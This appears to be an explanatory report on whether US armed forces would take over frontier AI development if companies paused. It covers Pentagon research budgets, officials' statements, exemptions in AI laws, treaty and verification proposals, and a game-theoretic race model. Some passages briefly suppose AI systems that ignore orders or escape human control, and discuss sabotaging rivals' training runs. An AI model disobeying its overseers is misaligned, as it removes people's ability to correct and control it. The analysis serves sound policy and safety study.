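# Would military AI programmes continue if civilian developers held back? The evidence from defence research funding

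## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Military AI programmes are the work that armed forces and defence ministries do or fund to research, buy and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, the civilian effort is much larger. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable general-purpose models, and the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) is one of their customers.

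Some researchers and campaigners want companies to stop or slow AI development because they think more capable AI could cause a catastrophe. A common reply is that the work would continue somewhere less visible. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists a pause that exempts national security among the ways restraint could backfire.

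A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anybody has reached at the time. The strongest form of the argument starts from the premise that civilians build these models today and armed forces have little reason to build their own while they can buy them. If a government paused frontier development but exempted defence, which is probably the easiest pause to get through a legislature, companies and universities would stop. The armed forces would take up the work, because they have large budgets, long practice in secrecy and a rival whose progress they cannot see. They would not need to be fast, since civilian development would have stopped. After some years, the best models in the world would be secret military ones. Nobody could then pause again, because a second pause would need a treaty on secret weapons research, which would be extremely hard to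 check.

The argument contains two objections to civilian restraint, that it would be futile and that it would do harm. Both depend on *displacement*, the movement into military programmes of work that civilians have stopped. Restraint would be futile only if nearly all of the work moved. If a military programme continued at a tenth of the civilian pace, restraint would still delay the work considerably. Restraint could do harm even if less of the work moved, provided that part was dangerous enough and hidden enough. It therefore matters exactly which work the armed forces would continue.

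### Four meanings of "push ahead"

In its most modest sense, "continue" means *continued use*, where the armed forces keep running models they already have. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender* reports that the Pentagon opened a platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025, first with Google's Gemini and later with Grok and ChatGPT, for more than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. If every company stopped training new models, such a platform could keep working for years as long as the suppliers left their models in place, but its use would not produce a more capable model.

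*Adaptation* goes a step further. The military takes a model that somebody else trained and fine-tunes it (trains it a little more on specialised data), hosts it on its own machines, or wraps it in software that lets it search files and operate other tools. This can make the model much more useful to an intelligence analyst or a logistics officer, but most of the limits on what the result can do still come from the original model.

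Another possibility is *commissioning*, in which the state pays or compels companies to keep developing frontier models. The engineers and data centres may well stay where they are, with only the customer and the legal basis changing.

*Own-build* means training a model from scratch, by or for a military and under its control. A contractor may do the training, so whether a project is own-build or commissioned depends on who controls the finished model. A company that takes defence money to keep improving its own product is doing commissioned work. The project is own-build if the armed forces own the resulting model and they alone decide how to use it and whether to extend it.

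People who make the argument in conversation tend to switch between these meanings, which matters because the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Continued use is easy to document, but a department's subscription to a chatbot is very weak evidence that it could train the chatbot itself. Only commissioning and own-build put frontier development under military control and so amount to displacement in the full sense.

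The phrase "become the frontier" can mislead in a similar way. If everybody stops, the best existing model is still a frontier model by the definition above, so an air force that keeps a copy has frontier AI without having advanced anything. The strong argument requires a military programme to go past the point at which civilian developers stopped.

### Four kinds of restraint

"Civilians hold back" is also imprecise. *Civilian restraint* is a general term for any decision by companies, universities or civilian regulators to stop, slow or limit AI development or its military use. Different kinds of restraint leave the armed forces in very different positions.

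A single company can refuse military customers altogether or sell to them with conditions. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon forbid the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, for mass domestic surveillance or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those terms restrict use but not development. A single company can also slow its own development. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", in which a leading laboratory uses its lead over competitors to do safety work. In theory, the laboratory could do this without anyone else's agreement. In all of these cases, the Pentagon's obvious response is *substitution*, which means replacing a supplier that refuses with one that agrees.

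Substitution gets much harder if the leading developers voluntarily pause together. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI joined calls to slow AI development, as reported in América TeVé's *Fundadores de empresas de IA y capitalistas de riesgo celebran exhorto*. A voluntary pause has no legal force, though, and a government that wants a participant to resume can offer it a contract.

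A national law legally binds at least the companies and laboratories within the country. Its effect on military work depends mainly on whether it contains a *national-security exemption*, a clause that excludes military or intelligence work. Without one, the law also binds the country's own armed forces, but not those of other countries. A treaty can bind the armed forces of several countries if its terms cover them, but the main concern is then that some countries might cheat.

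The table compares these kinds of restraint under each of the four meanings. The pause, the law and the treaty are all assumed to restrict the training of more capable models but not to affect existing ones.

| Restraint | Continued use | Adaptation | Commissioning | Own-build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by one company | Open, with other suppliers | Open, with other suppliers | Open, with other companies | Open |
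| Voluntary industry pause | Open | Open | Open, if a company breaks ranks or the state compels it | Open |
| National law with exemption | Open | Open | Open, for military work | Open |
| National law without exemption | Open | Open, below the law's limit | Closed, unless somebody breaks the law | Closed, unless somebody breaks the law |
| Treaty that covers armed forces | Open | Open, below the treaty's limit | Closed, unless a party cheats | Closed, unless a party cheats |

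None of the restraints in the table rules out continued use, so the claim that "the military will carry on" is almost automatically true in its weakest sense. The strong argument depends on the two right-hand columns. An activity marked "open" is one that the restraint does not forbid, whether or not anyone could actually do it.

### Will, permission and capacity

Displacement requires three conditions at once. The people in charge of a military must want to continue after civilians stop (*will*). The law, any treaty in force and the legislature that approves the money must let them (*permission*). And they must be able to get the chips, electricity, data, money and staff the work requires (*capacity*).

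Statements that officials want to continue military AI programmes are easy to find. *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) quotes the department's chief information officer answering "No" to the proposal, then in the news, for a six-month pause. His answer shows what one senior official wanted in May 2023, but not whether the Pentagon could have trained a frontier model that summer if the companies had stopped.

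Displacement fails if any one of the conditions is missing. A military with will and permission but no capacity ends up with a well-funded programme and a mediocre model. One with capacity and permission but no will may prefer to wait and buy a model. If only permission is missing, the programme either does not start or starts illegally, in which case the military has to hide it from its own country's auditors and courts as well as from foreign spies.

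The structure is easier to see in symbols:

P(displacement) = P(will) × P(permission | will) × P(capacity | will and permission)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose, for illustration, that will is 95%, permission 80% and capacity 30%. The product is about 23%, but someone who looked only at will would be nearly certain that militaries would push ahead. The capacity figure also depends on what "push ahead" means, since continued use needs very little capacity and own-build needs a great deal.

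The formula includes conditions because the three factors influence one another. A defence ministry that badly wants to continue can lobby for an exemption and, over enough years, turn money into capacity. Civilian restraint would also change capacity, though it is not obvious in which direction. A pause would leave skilled engineers and large data centres with less to do, so a military could hire the engineers and rent the data centres. But it would also reduce the commercial revenue that pays for new chips and data centres. What armed forces can do today is therefore an imperfect guide to what they could do if civilians stopped, and this accounts for much of the disagreement about the claim.

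There is at least a reason not to take capacity for granted. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The Defense Innovation Ecosystem* (2026) that the Pentagon could once steer American technology through the size of its research spending, but no longer can. Private companies now account for three-quarters of US research and development and, together with their markets, they drive much of the leading work in AI.

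One measure of capacity will come up often. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, that is, single additions or multiplications of the kind that computers do with decimal numbers). It follows from the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed that the software manages to use, and time. Take 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, run them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and assume that the software uses 40% of their speed:

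10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why compute is a useful measure for this question. Chips and electricity have to be bought from someone, and the chips take up space. The measure is rough, because better methods and data can get more capability out of the same number of operations.

### Who does what in the Pentagon

The Pentagon funds AI through offices with quite different jobs rather than a single programme.

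The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for high-risk research. It does no research itself and runs no laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). About 100 programme managers, who usually stay for three to five years, design projects and award contracts to companies, universities, non-profit organisations and federal laboratories. DARPA reports an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. That money covers all the agency's fields, from biology to aircraft.

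The armed services have their own research offices: the Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. All three pay for research at universities. The Department of War's *FY27 DURIP* notice covers a programme they sponsor together, which buys scientific instruments for universities. The Army Research Office's *ARO BAA Amendment 10 NOV 2021* (2021) described the office as "focused exclusively on extramural basic research", which means fundamental science done by outsiders. The Office of Naval Research has a wider brief, from basic science up to equipment for sailors and marines. Individual grants can be small. A typical award in the navy's scheme for early-career academics is $750,000 over three years, according to the Office of Naval Research's *2026 Young Investigators*, and pays for things like student stipends and laboratory equipment.

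The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) works on getting AI to its users. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), it leads the department's policy on data and AI, provides digital infrastructure on which the services can develop and deploy systems, and spreads proven tools. In August 2025 the office began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary of defense. Some analysts see this as a demotion. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told an interviewer for Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move lets the office work faster.

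Under a January 2026 memorandum, DARPA now reports directly to the same under secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The under secretary, Emil Michael, is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice chair of the government's Super Intelligence Task Force. In November 2026 he warned that, without a clear federal framework, "535 legislators" might write a regulation "that could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws that apply*. An official who oversees military AI therefore has a role in shaping the rules for civilian AI, so will and permission are less separate in practice than in principle.

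### The evidence and its weak points

Budgets, calls for proposals and contracts are the strongest evidence, and they mostly concern unclassified work. Even for that work, the categories can be too broad to be useful. América TeVé reported that an analyst at PitchBook, a market-research firm, put US defence spending on autonomous systems and AI at $13.5 billion. That figure covers both drones and language models, so it does not show how much could go towards training a model.

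Classified programmes are the obvious gap in the public evidence. The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, which orders the armed forces to become "AI-first", has six public pages and a classified annex (Singh, 2026, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*). The lack of any public sign of a secret frontier model does not prove that there is none, but secrecy cannot replace evidence, since it could be used to "support" any claim about what the military has.

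In a few historical cases, scientists or companies turned down military work, and sometimes others took it over. People tend to remember the dramatic cases. A project that ended because nobody suitable would do it leaves less of a trace than one that found a new contractor, so the record probably overstates how reliable substitution was.

The events of 2026 come closest to a direct test, because AI companies held back and the Pentagon responded. They are also so recent that conclusions drawn from them may soon need revising. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), the Air Force ordered its contractors in mid-July to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, then told them within a month that they could disregard the order for now.

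## Would armed forces want to continue, and would the rules let them?

The displacement argument rests on five claims: a civilian pause would exempt the armed forces, they would want to continue, they would overtake the companies' last models, no later pause could be extended to them, and the world would be worse off as a result. One informal estimate is that overtaking the companies would take about three years. No calculation accompanies this figure, so it is a guess that a rich and secretive organisation could catch up quickly while everyone else stood still. The other four claims have received more careful treatment, mostly from people writing about pauses in general.

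### Which pauses leave the armed forces out

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a pause could happen. The mildest resembles the "surgical pause" by a leading laboratory and ends when a competitor catches up, which at present would take a few months. A government could instead impose a moratorium on the companies in its own country. This could last much longer, and Bostrom associates it with greater risks of militarisation and of a "self-coup", in which people already in power use AI to escape the limits on their power. Several governments could also agree on a prohibition. If it covered every new frontier system and was effectively verified, it might avoid the risk of militarisation, but Bostrom fears that it could become permanent or need totalitarian enforcement.

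Displacement is therefore a concern mainly with national moratoria, because a few months' delay at one company hardly gives a defence ministry time to sign contracts, and a verified treaty without exemptions would ban the ministry's project along with everyone else's.

Bostrom says that exempting national security might lead to more emphasis on destructive uses, less transparency and democratic oversight, a greater danger of AI-assisted coups, and perhaps less competent work on alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend). He does not estimate how likely a government is to grant such an exemption. Some supporters of a pause reject the point about alignment. They doubt that outside safety researchers have changed much at the companies, so they see little to lose if the work becomes secret. A few would welcome secrecy because they expect it to slow the research.

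### Why armed forces would want the work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider a moratorium in which the major powers agree to stop development once tests show that a model can, for example, hack computer systems or operate autonomously. They object that militaries want exactly these capabilities. Armed forces might therefore buy a model because of the same test results that would persuade a company to stop developing it.

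They also cite fear as a motive, since officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system if the only alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. For comparison, they note that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

Armed forces' desire for more capable AI doesn't explain why they would continue in every case. They want software that can break into an enemy's network, but not software that ignores orders, which is the danger that worries many advocates of a pause. A test that revealed hacking ability could therefore make a general more willing to continue, while one that revealed disobedience could make the same general less willing. In the second case, the argument that the military would continue has to rest on fear of a rival, which gives it a reason to proceed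 even with a system that its own officers distrust.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this kind of fear into a small mathematical model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

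A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, since the team then expects s where it would otherwise expect s × (1 − e). Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has now made a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, that is, when s × e/μ = 1/n. This gives

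s = μ / (e × n)

as long as the result is below 1. Otherwise every team takes full precautions. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams reduce their enmity to 0.5, the formula gives complete safety.

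The risk tends to rise when teams know their own capability. In the first of these examples, it goes from 50% to 67%. Secrecy between rivals has no such consistent effect. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each can also see the other's. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the secret race is riskier, at 56% compared with 42% for the open one. Secrecy alone is therefore not enough to show that a secret military race must be more dangerous than an open commercial one.

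In the version without information, the risk depends on enmity and the number of teams only through their product. If a pause replaced five companies, whose enmity towards one another is 0.4, with two defence ministries whose enmity is 1, the product would stay at 2 and, with μ = 1, the risk would stay at 50%. Moving the race into the armed forces would make it more dangerous only if enmity rose by a larger factor than the number of teams fell.

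The model cannot show that the race would move there, however, because it takes capacity for granted. Every team draws its capability at random from the same range, so a ministry without a data centre could turn out to be as capable as the leading company. No team has to buy chips or hire anyone, and none can decide to stay out. Armstrong and colleagues do hint at what would happen if capacities differed. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them, e, up to a maximum of 1. A military far enough behind the leader therefore puts no pressure on it to cut safety, however much the two sides hate each other.

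### Working in secret

One objection to expecting a military to overtake the companies' last models is that research is cumulative. If each advance depends on the one before, a group that cannot read anyone else's results has to make every advance itself. Suppose ten groups each make one advance a year on average, at random times, and the next level of capability takes ten advances in sequence. The groups would reach it in about a year if they shared everything. If they shared nothing, each would need ten years on average, and the fastest would typically take nearly six.

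These numbers overstate the objection, because a defence ministry need not run ten isolated cells. It could put everyone into one programme and let them talk freely within it. It would also start with whatever the companies had published or handed over before the pause. It would lose the flow of new results from outside, and that loss would grow with time. Three years looks optimistic in light of the objection, but even a slow programme can overtake civilian developers if they have stopped advancing.

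The programme would probably be hard to hide. Training a frontier model currently takes many thousands of specialised chips, whose sale governments can track, and buildings and a power supply to match. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point against a "Manhattan Project" for AI, which a US congressional commission has suggested. They picture a desert compound that satellites would easily spot and rivals could attack.

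This is hard to reconcile with their case against a moratorium, which is that a treaty without verification would be ineffective because each side would fear the other's secret work. If satellites can find a national AI project, some verification must be possible. The two positions are compatible only if outsiders can locate the project's buildings but cannot tell what work is done there.

There is some reason to think that rules would not stop armed forces from continuing, because military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on arms control and rivalry in AI, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place the technology in an arms-control "dead zone". Nuclear programmes have distinctive facilities, but military and civilian AI often do the same thing on the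 same machines, so an inspector trying to tell them apart would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. The problem would persist during a pause, because existing models would go on running in civilian data centres. From above, such a centre might look much the same whether it was running a model for customers or training a new one for an air force.

How visible AI projects are to rivals also depends on how AI is built. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt, says rivals can probably see large AI projects today because these need so many chips. It warns that this could change.

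The displacement argument leaves out the risk of sabotage, which military AI projects face as long as they remain visible. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, with methods ranging from cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If they are right, a military with the will, permission and capacity to build a frontier model might still be prevented from finishing it.

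### Whether the prediction creates the programme

A week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* attacked its assumption that AI would be securitised. By this he means that AI, or decisions about it, would move from civilian and commercial circles into the national-security apparatus. Many writers treated this as certain, but Leicht saw little sign of it in the United States in 2025. He argued that if the Pentagon were secretly pursuing frontier AI, one would expect leading researchers to disappear into it, a massive purchase of chips, or broad contracts with AI companies, and he could find none of these.

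He also saw good reasons for the government to stay out. Private investors were already paying for the work, competition kept American laboratories advancing, and a takeover would have been expensive and unpopular with the technology investors in President Trump's coalition. Leicht attributed the many predictions of a takeover to incentives. Established AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep newcomers out, and defence start-ups stood to win contracts. Safety advocates might hope that Republicans would regulate a strategic asset more readily than a consumer product. Once enough influential people repeat the prediction, others start to write policy that assumes a takeover, which makes one more likely.

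Repeating the displacement argument can encourage the military programmes it predicts, whether or not it is true. An official who hears that defence AI would lead the field three years after a civilian pause has a reason to start a programme now.

Leicht's reasoning also poses a problem for supporters of a pause. Most of the barriers he sees to a government programme are reasons to leave a successful private industry alone, and a pause would end that success. The government would have no commercial progress to protect and no better model to buy next year. It would therefore have a stronger motive to run its own programme than in the scenario he described, even if the loss of commercial revenue left it less able to do so.

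### What officials have said

When officials talk about AI, they mix adoption, which includes continued use and adaptation, with frontier development. An official who is enthusiastic about adoption may have no plans for frontier development, so a remark is evidence of what armed forces would want to continue only if it is clear which of the two it refers to.

In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Several people in defence circles opposed it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023) reports that John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, rejected the idea at a conference on 3 May because potential adversaries would not stop if the United States did. He also suggested that a global halt would be virtually impossible, according to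 Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023). Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that a six-month pause would be enough for the United States to lose its lead. Two weeks earlier, three witnesses had told a Senate subcommittee that a pause would be neither practical nor militarily advisable, according to Defense Daily.

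In these remarks, Sherman and Martell argued that companies should not stop frontier development, but did not promise that the Pentagon would take over if they did. Martell's description of his own department gave little reason to expect this. He said clean data and a dashboard would satisfy the vast majority of the demand for AI that he heard, since people mostly wanted to know where their staff were and how many tanks they had. He feared that users would trust generative AI too much.

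The strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026 is far more ambitious in tone, opening under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Even so, its public part mostly calls for adoption. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the memorandum describes a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" and tells the armed forces to build on their lead in "integrating this technology". On that account, the military's task is to adopt private-sector advances faster than its adversaries do.

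Other descriptions of the strategy fit this reading. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence specialists, lists seven projects that the memorandum names as pace-setters, including the chatbot platform GenAI.mil. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) cites the planned introduction of xAI's model Grok on classified and unclassified networks as an example of the department's commitment to rapid adoption. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeats the order to adopt faster but also demands rigorous testing (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Nothing in the strategy's public text suggests that the Pentagon would train its own frontier model, though the classified annex might include such a plan.

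On 23 September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI officer, responded to the AI executives' calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). In the fuller account in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Stanley closely tied American military strength to the companies. He said that the US technology sector was ahead and would stay ahead, and that the department wanted to "harness" its commercial dominance. He was also proud of the department's adoption of AI, with up to two million people using GenAI.mil in a week, compared with perhaps 80,000 who had used AI before.

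Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, called AI a race that the United States cannot lose, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, citing a Politico report. He could have meant building better models or making better use of them. President Trump took a plainer position, calling opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" and arguing that American restrictions would benefit China, MeriTalk reports. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zekâ Pentagon’u köşeye sıkıştırdı* adds that Trump and Vice President JD Vance considered the companies' calls for restraint insincere and wanted the work to continue at full speed.

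The most informative remarks came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees both DARPA and the CDAO. Asked on 16 September whether the government should own part of the industry, he said "I hope not," according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He did not want the government "to get in the middle" of companies that had become some of the world's largest. He also suggested that companies could voluntarily pause certain developments while they worked to understand the risks. He would have had little reason to say either thing in public if he planned to take over frontier development as soon as the companies slowed down.

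Michael also said at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the armed forces were still conservative in their use of AI for fighting and "not that sophisticated" at generating targets with it, as reported in Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*.

Together, the statements are strong evidence that the Pentagon wants to keep using AI and wants American companies to keep improving it. They contain very little about the Pentagon building its own AI. They also come from people who want to prevent a pause and so have a reason to exaggerate how pointless one would be.

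Current officials' statements are a better guide to whether the military would want to continue after a voluntary pause than after a mandatory one. If the companies stopped voluntarily, the same officials would still be in charge, and their talk of disarmament suggests that they would look for a way to continue. A mandatory pause would need a different government, or at least a Congress alarmed enough to overrule the current one, and such a Congress might be equally alarmed about military AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, quoted in Népszava, said that a runaway AI could damage the Pentagon as it could any other organisation, and accused the department of avoiding its responsibility to assess the risk.

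### What existing rules exempt

The best-known national-security exemption is in the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to an AI system that serves exclusively military, defence or national-security ends, and it makes no difference what kind of organisation is doing the work, according to TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). The exclusion therefore covers private contractors as well as armies.

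The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A model that a contractor trains only for an air force would fall outside the Act, but if a company sells a general-purpose model to both the public and an air force, the Act still covers the public product. The exclusion therefore gives more room to building models specifically for armed forces than to buying ordinary commercial ones, a pattern on which the displacement argument depends. European firms already do some work of this kind. TNW reports that the French company Mistral has been building defence models with the German firm Helsing since early 2025.

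European legislators had a constitutional reason for the exclusion, since the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a separate agreement open to countries outside Europe, also excludes national defence. Neither text imposes a pause, so they are indirect evidence of how one would look, but they support the premise that lawmakers who regulate AI tend to leave the armed forces out.

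In the United States, the Pentagon hardly needs exemptions because few AI rules could apply to it. A state cannot regulate a federal agency unless Congress consents, so neither California's 2025 frontier-model law (SB 53) nor New York's RAISE Act can bind the department. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A company that trains a model under a defence contract has less protection, and duties to publish safety plans or report incidents could still affect the project. But those laws are about disclosure and do not limit how capable a model may become.

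President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). These are duties for corporations, and nothing in them would stop the Pentagon from training its own model.

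Whether a federal pause applied to the armed forces could depend heavily on its wording. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place, according to MeriTalk. American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. A pause that forbade any "person" to train a model above some limit would bind contractors, but it could exempt the Pentagon's own staff even without a national security exception. To stop both, Congress would have to name federal agencies in the law.

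Congress can also block a military AI programme by withholding money. The Pentagon may spend only what Congress has appropriated, and only for the purposes Congress has approved. A frontier training programme would be expensive enough to need approval from at least the few members who oversee classified budgets. Under present law, the need for that approval is a more serious obstacle to the Pentagon building its own frontier model than any AI regulation.

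### Treaties that would cover armed forces

Several proposals would bind militaries along with everyone else. The MIRI agenda calls for a *Halt*, a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field can justify confidence that it is safe to resume, which could take decades. Before that, governments would build an "Off Switch", meaning the legal, technical and institutional means to monitor and stop dangerous work on demand. According to Bostrom's summary, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a treaty of unlimited duration that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. A military exemption would defeat the purpose of either plan, since both rest on the belief that superhuman AI is dangerous whoever builds it.

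*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares the Halt with a US National Project, in which the American government races to develop advanced AI and take control of it worldwide. The paper rates the National Project as high-risk for loss of control, war and the lasting entrenchment of bad rulers or values, and low-risk only for misuse by outsiders such as terrorists. It rates the Halt as medium-risk for entrenchment and low-risk for the other three. These ratings come from people who already favour a halt, though they concede that it would be difficult to implement. The agenda's roughly 400 research questions include some that would have to be answered for a treaty to work, such as which computers inspectors would need to watch and how they could tell that a known data centre was not breaking the rules.

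Bostrom sketches a more limited arrangement in which the United States and China, if their projects were about equally advanced, might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. This would be much easier to check than a ban on military AI, because an inspector can see that a machine is switched off without learning what it is for. But the arrangement would not cover undeclared centres, and it would be costly because idle centres cannot serve customers either.

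Vaynman and Volpe, who regard AI as a dead zone for arms control, propose an "AI cartel" instead of limits on the technology itself. Leading states and companies would agree on watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols, so that outsiders could tell military systems from civilian ones. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including access to government customers. The cartel would not stop an army from training a frontier model. But if the army had joined and kept to the standards, it could be harder to pass the model off as civilian, which would weaken the claim that nobody could ever negotiate a later pause.

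## How US defence agencies fund AI research at universities

The Pentagon has paid universities to study AI for decades, and it would still have the staff, budget and legal authority to do so if every AI company stopped developing AI. Its research funding is therefore an obvious place to look for a military programme that could take over from the companies. The Pentagon divides up this money long before any scientist applies for it, and what the money can achieve depends a good deal on that division.

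### Three kinds of research money

The Pentagon sorts research and development into eight numbered budget categories. Basic research (6.1) pays for studies that aim at greater knowledge without a particular product in mind. Applied research (6.2) looks for ways to meet a recognised military need. Advanced technology development (6.3) pays for building technology and testing it in roughly realistic conditions. Most of the money in the higher categories goes on turning prototypes into equipment and keeping that equipment up to date.

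Suppose image-recognition software mistakes a tank for a bus after somebody alters a few pixels. A mathematician with a 6.1 grant might study why neural networks make such mistakes. A 6.2 project might look for a way to protect software that searches aerial photographs, and a 6.3 project might test the improved software on a drone in flight. University groups do a lot of 6.1 work and much less 6.3 work.

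The latest figures come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists the research budget line by line.

| | Fiscal 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | $2.40 billion | $2.14 billion | −11% |
| Applied research (6.2) | $7.94 billion | $6.09 billion | −23% |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) | $17.48 billion | $17.44 billion | about 0% |
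| All research, development and testing | $210.4 billion | $343.7 billion | +63% |
| DARPA | $4.79 billion | $5.04 billion | +5% |

DARPA's funding appears twice in the table, once in its own row and again within the other rows. DARPA's 2026 figure is higher than the $4.322 billion the agency reports as enacted because it includes $467 million from the July 2025 budget reconciliation law.

Basic research in every field, from oceanography to materials science, accounts for about 1.1% of the 2026 total. Its share would fall to 0.6% under the 2027 request, mainly because the request for everything else is so large.

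Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* (2026) reported a much steeper fall in research spending than the Department of Defense's own tables show. Congress may not accept even the smaller cuts in those tables. For 2026, the department requested $2.27 billion for basic research and $6.02 billion for applied research, and it received more for both. Its 2027 request for applied research is almost the same as its 2026 request. Congress had not yet passed the defence appropriations when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the 2027 request in August 2026.

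Defense One says that technology firms' willingness to pay for their own research might soften the effect of a funding cut. A civilian pause would remove that private funding as well as the companies' models.

The tables contain no total for AI research because much of it is funded under budget lines with other names. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) cites a request of $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024. A comparable number for 2027 would depend heavily on whether it included drones. The request for one office that works on drones, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, rises from $226 million to $54.6 billion, which is about 25 times the request for all basic research. Nearly all of that increase depends on Congress passing a separate reconciliation law.

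The Army has a separate budget line for AI in each of the three research categories. The three lines received $68 million in total in 2026, including $17 million for basic research, but the 2027 request includes no money for any of them. The Army may plan to fund the same work under broader headings, so this is weak evidence that it has lost interest. Even the 2026 total, though, is small for a technology that the department says it intends to dominate.

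### From an idea to a DARPA programme

A DARPA programme begins with a programme manager's idea, often brought from a university or a company. To get funding, the manager has to explain what the project is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new about the approach, what it would cost, and how anyone could tell halfway through whether it was working. The agency still uses these questions from George Heilmeier, its director in the mid-1970s. If an idea seems too uncertain for a full programme, the agency can first fund a "seedling", a small study that, as DARPA puts it, moves a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

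Once the agency's leaders approve the programme, the manager's office publishes a *broad agency announcement*, a public call for research proposals. The announcement specifies the problem and usually leaves the method to the applicants, whereas a normal military purchase specifies the product.

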